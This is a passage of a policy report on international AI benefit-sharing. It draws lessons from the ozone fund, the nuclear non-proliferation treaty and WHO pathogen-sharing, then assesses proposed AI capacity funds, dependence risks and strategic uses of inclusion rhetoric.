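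Seven developing and seven developed countries run the Fund through an executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Donors therefore can't impose a spending rule, or recipients award themselves more money, without majority support from the other group.

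Joint control can be slow, though. In 2016 governments gave the committee two years to write guidelines for funding HFC cuts, but it didn't agree on them until December 2024.

### How governments set the Fund's budget

Every three years, a panel of experts estimates what developing countries need to comply, and all the treaty's members negotiate a budget. The estimate gives poorer countries a figure to argue from, but it doesn't bind the donors. Before the latest talks in November 2026, the panel put the need for 2027–29 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, which is 41% to 57% of the estimated need.

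| | 2024–26 | 2027–29 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | $525.6 million | $360 million |
| Money carried over | $428.7 million | $335 million |
| Total budget | $965 million | $695 million |

The first total, from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, also includes $10.7 million in interest. New contributions will fall by almost a third.

The cut may be less harsh than it looks. According to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the environmental group EIA, the United States argued in 2025 that the previous budget had been too high and that the committee would probably approve little more than half of it for spending. The $335 million carried over gives that argument some support. But if the money went unspent because small ministries take years to prepare projects, a smaller budget could leave them short later.

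The results are still impressive. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), also from the Secretariat, reports that almost all countries have met their first HFC targets and that developing countries' production and consumption of HFCs began to fall in 2023. Kaur's *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund* calls the Fund a primary reason for the treaty's success. Kaur works for an American advocacy group that supports the treaty, but the dates when China and India joined also suggest that the Fund mattered.

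Money has not solved the problem of checking compliance. Scientists measure more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reported emissions account for. In November governments encouraged one another to share data voluntarily but could not agree on terms for hosting new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, keep them for the time being. All other members had to renounce them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to supply it promised to help. All members also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

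The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps countries treat cancer with radiation, breed hardier crops and control insects that spread disease. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends drawing lessons for AI from the agency's combination of inspections and technical assistance. But members must pay for inspections through the IAEA's regular budget, while the main technical cooperation fund relies on voluntary contributions. Developing countries have long complained that this makes the assistance, which they value most, less secure.

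The technical help is also a weak reward for renouncing weapons, because IAEA members can receive it without joining the treaty, as Pakistan has for decades.

India got an even better deal without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology anyway. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty could fairly ask what they had gained.

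The older complaint is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises has disarmed. The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so countries without weapons could no longer make its renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

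Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Inspections and the treaty's rules probably helped. It's less clear that technical assistance helped, since many members could never have built a bomb and others relied on American protection. All these members also gained from their neighbours' promises not to build one. This supports the universal-risk reply, since it suggests that a country may accept a limit mainly because it wants others to accept it too. The treaty's critics object that it exempts five countries from that limit.

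### Indonesia's flu samples

In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples of the virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that companies could use free samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus and prepare vaccines, so the refusal put everyone at greater risk, but it also led governments to negotiate over the issue.

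Four years later, WHO members adopted a framework for flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Countries share samples through a network of laboratories. Vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts with WHO, typically promising to donate part of their output in a pandemic or sell it at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also contribute about $28 million a year, roughly half its running costs.

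Those payments have arrived, but there has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether companies and their home governments would release the vaccines. The other side has not fully complied either. In 2018 American officials complained that China had withheld samples of another dangerous flu virus for more than a year.

The framework doesn't cover coronaviruses. After COVID-19, governments negotiated a broader Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025. They left the hardest part, the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits, for an annex. Under the plan, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, tests and medicines they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

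Negotiators of the PABS annex missed their first deadline and in May 2026 got another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and legally binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep pathogen data and when a company's obligations begin. Another dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company later.

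The wording of the contracts matters because a company that has just developed the only vaccine can demand almost any price. When talks resumed in September, developing countries were united in asking for binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had just warned that "ideological polarisation" over access to pathogens could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

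The September talks were calmer than that suggests. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found delegates closer to agreement but not yet there. After another round in November, governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### What seems to make limits acceptable

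Four agreements are too few to prove which features matter, especially since the Montreal Protocol had many advantages at once. But some differences between them are suggestive.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries predictable money. The budget of its Multilateral Fund stayed between $450 million and $573 million in every three-year period from 1994 to 2023, so a ministry could plan a ten-year phase-out with some confidence. Climate finance has been much less reliable. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they provided $83 billion in 2020 and met the target only in 2022, and much of the money came as loans.

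Voluntary funds can also fall far short of their targets without anyone breaking a pledge. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, the Adaptation Fund attracted about $50.2 million against an annual target of at least $300 million, according to EconoTimes' *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31* (2026).

Joint control probably helps recipients trust a fund and makes it harder for donors to use it as a tool of foreign policy. Donors still decide how much to pay in, so joint control can't make them generous.

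Substitutes may matter more than either. Under the Montreal Protocol, India could keep making refrigerators if it switched to different chemicals, and the Multilateral Fund could pay for the change. A country that renounces nuclear weapons may get help with a cancer clinic, but a clinic doesn't deter an invasion, so the country has no equivalent substitute unless an ally promises to defend it.

Finally, poorer countries got more when others needed something from them. China and India could have undone the ozone treaty by staying out, and Indonesia had samples of a widely feared virus.

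Refusing to share pathogens may not work so well again. Love (2026), of the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding them gives a country little leverage, because companies can often get them elsewhere and it's hard to trace whose sample led to which product. Love thinks governments have more power when a company asks permission to sell its product.

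### Where AI differs

Very few companies build frontier AI, and nearly all of them are in two countries. That makes limits easier to police but weakens most poorer countries' bargaining position. If Malawi refused to join an AI treaty, developers in California and Beijing could still comply with it. India has more to bargain with because of its large market and growing AI industry, as does DR Congo because of its minerals. Others would probably have to negotiate as a group. Following Love's reasoning, the African Union's members could jointly require AI companies to give local security teams early access to new models as a condition of selling in Africa. They would need to be willing to go without the products if the companies refused.

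Private ownership is another obstacle. The Multilateral Fund can pay for a patent, but a government can't promise to share a model that belongs to Anthropic. The flu framework is a better precedent because WHO signs contracts directly with companies. Even a contract might not be enough, since in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models. Any promise of access would therefore also need the agreement of the developer's home government.

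AI also changes much faster than refrigeration. The Fund's committee took eight years to agree on its HFC guidelines, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Any particular model or chip promised in a treaty would soon be obsolete. A promised share of developers' resources would keep its value longer, as with the flu vaccines. Developers could promise a fixed percentage of their computing capacity, or access for defenders in every region on the same day as the first outside partners.

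The hardest problem is that the benefit a country receives can itself be dangerous. Nuclear negotiators faced this because the equipment that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Similarly, an AI model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can also help criminals attack the bank. Sometimes a country could receive the result without the tool, such as repaired software instead of the model that found the flaws. This is safer, but it leaves the country dependent on whoever runs the model, and that dependence is much of what critics object to.

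Giving poorer countries later deadlines worked well for ozone but would be risky for AI. Damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, so a few extra years of CFCs from countries that used little did limited harm. A single AI model that helps someone make a pathogen could cause a catastrophe wherever its developer is based. A new developer in Nigeria would therefore have to meet the same limits on dangerous abilities as one in California from the start. Rich countries could still pay for its safety tests, and regulators could give it more time to meet requirements that don't affect those dangers, such as routine paperwork.

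## AI funds and capacity-building offers

Poorer countries have received many promises of help with AI, but the main fund meant to provide it, the UN Global Fund for AI, was still only a proposal in late November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had published a plan for it almost 17 months earlier. If the fund reached its $3 billion target, it could pay for basic computing power and training in the poorest countries, but it would not give them frontier AI or a vote on how other countries control it.

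### The plan for a UN fund

The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in September 2024, to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments then asked Guterres how voluntary contributions could pay for AI capacity-building. He replied in July 2025 with a report to the General Assembly, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers:

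| Tier | Typical situation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Few experts, unreliable electricity and internet, and usually no AI strategy |
| 1 | Some computing power in universities or ministries, and pilot projects in areas such as health and farming |
| 2 | National data centres, stronger university courses and a growing number of start-ups |
| 3 | Wide use of AI in government and business |
| 4 | Companies that train their own large models |

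The fund would mainly serve tier 0 countries and aim to move a group of them up to tier 1 within two to four years. Each country would get some computing power, usable data, trained people, models it could adapt, and help with a national strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

A university in a tier 1 country could adapt an existing model to a local language, but could not train anything close to Mythos. The plan therefore offers much less than some supporters of benefit-sharing want. It may still be the right place to start, since a country without reliable electricity can't do much with a frontier model.

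Guterres proposed a steering committee to guide the fund, made up of donors, UN agencies and others, "including representatives of beneficiaries". Independent experts would assess the projects, and smaller donors and civil society groups would advise. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals.

The UN plan doesn't say how many votes recipients would have. In the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, they hold half the seats and can block a decision. The plan's wording would allow that arrangement, but it would also allow a steering committee of ten donors and one African official. Elsewhere in the report, Guterres suggests adapting the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, with "balanced representation" on the board, which would give recipients a larger say. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, so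 sharing seats with recipients evidently doesn't deter donors.

### Slow progress since the report

After publishing his plan, Guterres promised to start consulting governments and potential funders soon, according to the United Nations. In September 2025 he urged the Security Council to support the financing options, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he told leaders, "Our target is $3 billion", according to UN News (2026).

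By July 2026, Guterres was promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, still describes the fund as something he "has proposed" and mentions no pledges. His successor will have to raise the money or drop the proposal.

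The United Nations' tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, lists one completed milestone, the submission of the 2025 report. The General Assembly had formally requested only that report, which was to set out options for financing, and no government was obliged to choose one.

### What $3 billion would buy

About 6.9 billion people live in developing countries, so $3 billion comes to about 43 cents per person, or about 11 cents a year over four years.

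This understates what the fund could do, because the money would go mainly to the poorest countries. The least developed countries have roughly 1.2 billion people, so $3 billion would come to $2.50 per person. The UN counts 92 vulnerable countries, including small island and landlocked countries, and an equal split would give each about $33 million. Guterres's 2025 report gave a range of $1 billion to $3 billion, and at the lower end each country would get about $11 million.

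If a country spent a third of its $33 million on AI chips, at $40,000 each including servers and cooling, it could buy about 270. That many would be useful to a university, but it is far fewer than the roughly 1,700 that the abandoned American quotas would have let a buyer order freely. For most of these countries, then, cost limits access to chips much more than export controls do.

The UN's $3 billion target is tiny compared with what the industry spends. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and the target is 1.4% of that. Guterres said in New Delhi that the target was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion.

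Companies also give much larger sums to places that need them less. In October Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for AI agent safety research, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). That is more than seven times what the average vulnerable country would get from a fully financed UN fund. The research could benefit everyone, but it will also add to Britain's lead in evaluating AI.

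### Who might pay

Guterres expects governments and philanthropists to provide most of the money. He also lists less usual sources.

One funding option is a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion in a year would take $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate, about as much as the world spends in online shops each year, and $30 trillion at the lower rate. The scheme would therefore raise serious money only if nearly every big platform joined, but each platform could save money by staying out while its rivals paid.

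Guterres's precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France, the main source of the money, made the charge compulsory. Even so, the charge has raised only about $130 million a year on average, and raising $3 billion at that rate would take about 23 years.

Another option is to sell bonds. For vaccines, rich governments made legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds against those promises so that the vaccine alliance Gavi could spend the money at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Bonds suit vaccination because a child vaccinated today stays protected while donors pay off the debt. An AI chip bought in 2027 will probably be scrap before a donor makes its last payment in 2042, so bonds make more sense for buildings, power lines and training.

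The third idea is a debt swap, which would cancel part of a country's debt if the government spends the savings on computing and AI skills. A swap would ease debt payments of the kind Nigeria complained about at the UN, but the donor's view of what the country needs would determine how the savings are spent. Unconditional debt relief would let a finance minister spend them on something else, such as hiring nurses.

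### What others have offered

At a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025, African leaders resolved to set up a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. That would be about $40 per person on the continent, or some 90 times the UN's per-person target. Three months later, Guterres discussed a group of recent announcements that included this fund and warned that several had no clear source of money. He also said that even a fund covering all 54 African countries could leave out 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere.

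The New Delhi summit produced no comparable sum. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits India with drawing attention to the need to "democratise AI resources". The most concrete offer there was probably a UN-backed network for sharing training and expertise. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, 14 countries had nominated institutions by then, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Guinea, India, Kenya and Vietnam. By July there were more than 20. Slovakia was the only rich Western country among the original 14, so the network is mostly an offer by developing countries to one another.

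Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, pays for "public interest" AI such as open datasets and tools. It began with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its projects can help poorer countries, but that is not its only purpose.

The World Bank and other development banks lend for the things AI depends on, such as internet connections and digital public services. Much of this lending would happen without AI, so it is hard to say how much of it answers the objection. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. Guterres wrote that such UN programmes need larger and steadier funding.

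*Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South*, an opinion article published on a Chinese state website in July 2026, says that Beijing will provide 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. Shared among more than 130 developing countries, that is an average of seven or eight places per country each year, which could still matter to a ministry with two AI specialists. The article also lists planned cooperation centres for South-East Asian countries and for members of the African Union, the Arab League and the BRICS group.

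These offers come from the Chinese government. The World AI Cooperation Organization is separate from them, and its budget is unclear. The article, published on a state website, describes it as "a genuine seat at the drafting table" for neglected countries, but a state website would be expected to praise it. Members will find out how much influence they have when they first disagree with Beijing about a standard. China's more valuable contribution so far may be the models its companies let anyone download, which poorer countries can use without joining any organization.

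OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That averages $50,000 per clinic, partly in technology and support rather than cash. OpenAI also gave Indian users a free year of a basic paid version of ChatGPT. The clinic scheme is close to aid, while the free subscription looks more like ordinary marketing, though a student who used it to learn English still benefited.

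| Offer | Promised | Paid in | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | Target of $3 billion; pledges unclear | Nothing, as the fund doesn't exist yet | Nothing |
| Africa AI Fund | Target of $60 billion; sources unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| New Delhi summit | No binding sum | Nothing | Nothing |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch; target of $2.5 billion | Unclear | Unclear |
| World Bank | Digital loans; AI share unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
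| UNDP | Advice and assessments; sum unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| China | 5,000 training places; sum unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and the Gates Foundation | $50 million in money, technology and support | Unclear | Unclear |

The gaps in the last two columns make it easy to mistake targets for actual money. The second column adds up to more than $60 billion, but nearly all of that is from one fund with no clear backers. As remedies, Guterres proposes a forum where funders would share their spending plans and a yearly public report on the UN fund's results. Governments could start with these, since neither needs $3 billion.

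Results are even harder to judge than spending. The UN report praises a German training programme for officials and states that over 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. But no official implements a national strategy alone, so several graduates from the same ministry might each be counted for the same strategy, and some governments would have written one without the training. It would be better to measure whether trained officials later rejected bad systems or got better contracts.

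### Sharing computing power, models or profits

Donors can also share the benefits of AI in ways other than grants. In a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, Claire Dennis and her co-authors described the main options, which are to share the resources used to build AI, access to finished AI systems, or part of the money that AI earns. The reasons they gave for sharing were to support growth in poorer countries, to help those countries shape their own technology, and to serve diplomatic aims such as cooperation on AI governance.

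According to their paper, sharing computing power or powerful models does more for a country's independence than a cash payment, but it can spread dangerous capabilities. The table applies this trade-off to five more specific cases.

| What a country receives | Its control over the technology | Risk of spreading dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in its own data centre | High, while it can power and replace them | Depends on the number of chips and the models they run |
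| Free use of a foreign company's computers | Low | Lower, because the owner can watch for misuse |
| A frontier model it can download | High | Highest, because nobody can take the model back |
| Subsidised access to a model the developer runs | Low | Lower, if the safeguards work |
| A share of profits | None | Very low |

Offers that give a country more control over the most dangerous AI usually reduce everyone else's protection. But this conflict is mild for most of what poorer countries ask for. A model can translate medical advice into Kinyarwanda without being able to explain how to make a pathogen, and 270 chips are far too few to train a frontier model. They would be enough to strip the safeguards from a model someone else has already released, but so would a few rented chips. The most important decision for safety is therefore which models developers publish.

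Countries could get more computing from a small budget by sharing chips. Xinhua reported that participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropists. If ten universities each used their own chips one day in five, a shared pool could do the same work with perhaps a third as many. But the country hosting the pool could cut off the others in a dispute, so members would need an agreement on who gets access and when.

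Chatham House recommends similar "compute coalitions". One of its examples is an African initiative that develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies. The currency matters because a hospital that pays in dollars can lose its AI service when the local currency falls, even if the dollar price hasn't changed.

A share of profits would avoid most of the danger and could grow with the industry. A company that promised 1% of its profits would pay $1 billion in a year when it made a profit of $100 billion, and three such companies could fill the UN fund in that time. But a developer that spends everything it earns on new data centres might report no profit and pay nothing for a decade. A share of revenue would bring in money sooner, but companies would be more likely to resist it because they would have to pay even in years when they made a loss.

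Payments also have to start before the harm does. If AI replaces call centre workers in Manila in 2028, a share of profits that arrives in 2040 will come too late to help them pay their rent.

### Which claims the offers answer

The offers address the complaint about access better than the other complaints, but only where money is the obstacle. A fund could pay for a subscription, a data centre or the staff who repair security flaws. It could not have given Razorpay early access to Mythos, or kept Claude Fable 5 running during the American ban in June. That kind of access requires a promise from the developer and its government, which no major offer so far includes.

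These funds and offers only partly answer the priority claim. They are all about development, so diplomats who work on them are not neglecting development to focus on catastrophic risks. But someone who thinks clinics and electricity should come first may find even a generous AI fund irrelevant. The plan for the UN fund does allow for reliable energy and internet connections, which would be useful even if the AI projects failed. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave a good reason to start with these basics in the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where he wrote that the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

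Funding addresses the authorship claim only if recipients also gain control. Half the votes on the UN fund's committee would let them decide how to spend $3 billion, but not which dangerous capabilities a company must test for or who gets the next Mythos. Guterres argues that basic capacity would help countries take part in discussions of standards, and he is probably right, because a delegation with its own engineers can spot a bad clause. But expertise helps only if a country is included in those discussions, and Kenya's limited part in the joint language test suggests that even inclusion may not be enough.

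The offers may even strengthen the interest claim. Guterres told donors that neglected regions would become "new markets for innovation, services and growth", and described the fund as a small price for something that would also benefit AI companies. He also suggested that companies provide services cheaply in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". A critic could quote those lines as proof that the aid is meant to win customers. But a trade can benefit both sides, and appealing to companies' self-interest may be necessary to get them to pay. The terms of the offers are better evidence than the motives behind them. For example, a company that cares more about helping than about securing a captive market should be willing to let its customers switch to other providers.

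### Does the money buy consent?

Some critics say that funds like these buy consent. A government that objects to rules it had no part in writing may drop its objection to avoid losing a data centre. Its signature would then be weak evidence that it thinks the rules are fair.

One defense of offering countries money to sign an AI agreement is that governments often make such deals, and few people think China's and India's consent to the ozone treaty was worthless because it came with funding. But Malawi has far less to bargain with than China and India did, so it would find such an offer much harder to refuse.

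The planned UN fund is less open to this criticism than a treaty fund, because a country could receive the money without accepting any limits on AI. That also makes it weaker, because donors would get no promise in return. Donors to the ozone fund were paying for the reduction in ozone damage that they wanted. The lack of a promise may be one reason the UN fund has taken so long.

A fair compromise might be to keep basic help unconditional and attach conditions only to help that carries a risk. Every poor country could get training and language data, for example, while a country that wanted a large data centre would have to secure it and report serious incidents. To show that they weren't buying silence, donors could commit the money for several years and rule out cutting it over a country's votes or statements at the UN.

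### Does it create dependence?

The other criticism is that the offers make poorer countries depend on whoever supplies the technology. South Centre's *Statement on AI for Africa Initiative* (2025) warned that African countries could end up "dependent on external platforms, tools, and models". The two civil society coalitions in Geneva made the same complaint about infrastructure. The Chinese article is unusually explicit on this point, praising Beijing for "weaving a web of mutual dependence".

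Free access can create dependence through ordinary decisions, without coercion. Suppose a company gives a health ministry $1 million in credits for two years. The ministry builds a system for its clinics on that company's model, trains nurses to use it and stores its records in the company's format. In the third year, the company begins charging $500,000 a year. Moving to a rival would cost $800,000 and take six months, so the ministry stays and pays, even if the rival would be cheaper in the long run.

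The best reply is that refusing help doesn't make a country independent. Most poor countries already rely on foreign phones, software and cloud services. Chatham House describes their choice in AI as between closed American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. A ministry that turned down the credits would probably rent the same model later at full price, or go without. Going without could harm patients, for example if a nurse missed a dangerous infection that the model could have helped her catch.

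That reply is a good argument against refusing all offers, but not against asking for better ones. The ministry in the example could have insisted on keeping its records in an open format and testing a second model before the credits ran out. If that lowered the ministry's switching cost from $800,000 to $200,000, the company would have a good reason to keep its price down. Downloadable models also help because the supplier can't switch off a copy that is already running, though someone still has to maintain it and check its safety.

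An interviewer in Bridgetown asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency. She said it should be a condition of the sale that the buyer can say "No more", allAfrica reported. Such a switch would protect Barbados from a model that attacked its banks, but not from a supplier that wanted to leave or was ordered to by a foreign government. A contract would therefore also need a notice period and a right to move the data elsewhere.

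Closing the UN fund after a few years, as Guterres proposes, could either reduce dependence or make it worse. Donors are more likely to give to a fund with an end date. But chips wear out, trained staff leave for better-paid jobs and electricity still has to be paid for. If the fund buys a country 270 chips and closes in year four, the government will soon have to replace them from its own budget or accept whatever a company or a foreign power offers. The first grant should include a plan for those later costs.

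## When inclusion and development language is used to resist oversight

Governments and companies sometimes invoke poorer countries' interests to resist limits they oppose for other reasons. Tobacco companies are the clearest case, because their own documents describe the plan to do this. The evidence on AI is thinner and consists mostly of votes and speeches. Russia's opposition to UN work on military AI fits the pattern best. China's record is mixed, and the United States usually says openly why it objects.

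Strategic use means invoking poorer countries' interests to avoid a limit that the speaker opposes for other reasons. It is different from having mixed motives. An Indian minister may sincerely want both AI for farmers and less paperwork for Indian software companies.

One way to test whether a stated concern is the real one is to address it and see whether the speaker still objects. Suppose a company says it opposes a safety law because the law would deprive African start-ups of models they can download, and lawmakers then exempt every model that such a start-up could afford to run. If the company keeps fighting the law, it was probably worried about something else. Outsiders rarely get to try this, so they usually have to infer motives from what speakers do elsewhere.

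### What the tobacco papers showed

In 1998 a legal settlement in Minnesota forced cigarette companies to make millions of pages of internal documents public. An expert committee working for the World Health Organization (WHO) searched them and reported in July 2000 that the companies had tried to persuade developing countries that tobacco control was a rich-world agenda pursued at their expense. That argument is very close to the priority claim about AI.

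The tobacco companies needed someone more sympathetic than a Philip Morris executive to make the argument, such as a farmer from Zimbabwe, so they funded an international association of tobacco growers. A 1988 industry planning paper said the association could "front" for the industry's Third World lobbying at WHO and win over countries that disliked multinational companies. The companies also encouraged the argument that WHO should spend its money on other health problems instead.

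Many developing countries disagreed with what the tobacco industry said on their behalf. When governments negotiated WHO's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, African delegations worked as a bloc for strong rules, including a ban on advertising. The United States, Germany and Japan wanted weaker rules.

The economic worry was still real for a few countries, although the companies had presented it as a problem for the whole developing world. Malawi has long depended on tobacco for around half of its export earnings, and it joined the treaty only in 2023. The World Bank concluded in 1999 that most countries would lose few or no jobs overall if people smoked less, because smokers would spend the money on other things, but that a handful of tobacco-growing economies could suffer.

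Tobacco is an imperfect precedent for AI. Cigarettes do almost nothing for a poor country's health or schools, while AI might do a lot, so a government that worries about losing access to AI has a much better case. There also seems to be no comparable collection of internal papers on how AI companies lobby in developing countries. The tobacco plans became public only through a lawsuit, about ten years after the industry made them.

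### Signs that help tell the two apart

Without internal papers, four questions are useful:

- **Cost:** Does the speaker give anything up for the position?
- **Consistency:** Does the speaker ask for the same thing in other forums, including where it is inconvenient?
- **Alternatives:** Does the speaker propose another safeguard against the same danger?
- **Stricter rules:** Does the speaker still support inclusion when the included countries want tighter limits?

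The last question is probably the most revealing, because a sincere supporter of inclusion has to accept results they dislike. What a country gives up is a less reliable sign of sincerity, since a poor country may have little to give up. Failing to propose an alternative is also weak evidence of insincerity, since a small delegation may lack the staff to draft one.

Sierra Leone does well on these questions. According to a UN summary, its foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Africa had suffered after every critical invention, and mentioned slavery and gunpowder. He used that history to ask for more control, through a global framework that would limit the harm from concentrating so much power in a few countries and companies. Fourteen months later Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, so it asked for oversight in a second forum.

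### Russia's record, question by question

In December 2024 Russia's representative urged the Security Council to stop the Global South from falling behind and to avoid "new forms of colonialism", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). In the same speech, Russia protested that the United States had blacklisted NtechLab, a Russian facial recognition company that the European Union had already sanctioned over human rights abuses. Russia, which was then using weapons with AI in Ukraine, also said it was premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for such weapons.

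These words can be compared with Russia's voting record at the UN. The General Assembly's disarmament committee held the first three votes in the table, and its economic committee held the last.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | Against | For |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against | Against |
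| Russia's text on civilian AI, 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 | For | Objected |

The 2024 vote is the strongest evidence of strategic use of inclusion language. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that the text, which was not binding, encouraged governments to address the risks of military AI and to help developing countries by sharing knowledge. Almost the whole Global South supported it, and only North Korea joined Russia in voting no. Russia opposed the countries that inclusion is meant to benefit when they wanted more scrutiny of something Russia does.

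Russia's defence is that governments were using the wrong forum. In September 2026 its deputy UN ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that the West would try to impose a self-serving approach through the Security Council, where Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, adds that Repkin complained of closed summits on military AI that left out most developing countries.

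Those complaints are partly right, since Africa has three of the Council's 15 seats and none of the permanent ones. But Liberia, which holds one of the three, took the opposite view of the Council's role at the same meeting. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that any technology affecting war and sovereignty fell "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Kenya had also co-hosted the 2024 summit on military AI, as South Korea's representative pointed out in the earlier Council debate.

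Repkin deserves some credit for proposing an alternative, a group of government experts in Geneva that deals with autonomous weapons. By his account, the group agreed in early September on a report with a working definition of such weapons and ways to keep them under human control. But the group works by consensus, so Russia can block anything it dislikes. Repkin also said that each state decides for itself what form human control takes, which leaves little for an international rule to specify.

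Russia asks for much the same things in other forums, at least in words. In July a deputy foreign minister said that AI should serve all countries and not a narrow circle of states and corporations, according to *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Russia's commitment to consensus is less steady. Repkin told the Council that talks must rest on consensus, but two months later Russia took its own resolution to a vote, and it passed with 57 countries opposed. Any opponent can force a vote at the UN, but Russia could have changed the text further or withdrawn it.

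That resolution supports the UN's scientific panel and its Dialogue on AI, and covers technology transfer, linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty". According to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), other delegations had accused Russia during the talks of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary and overemphasising open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most disputed passages. Its deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov said afterwards that some countries had opposed prioritising help for developing countries. He told Sputnik, in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), that supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them.

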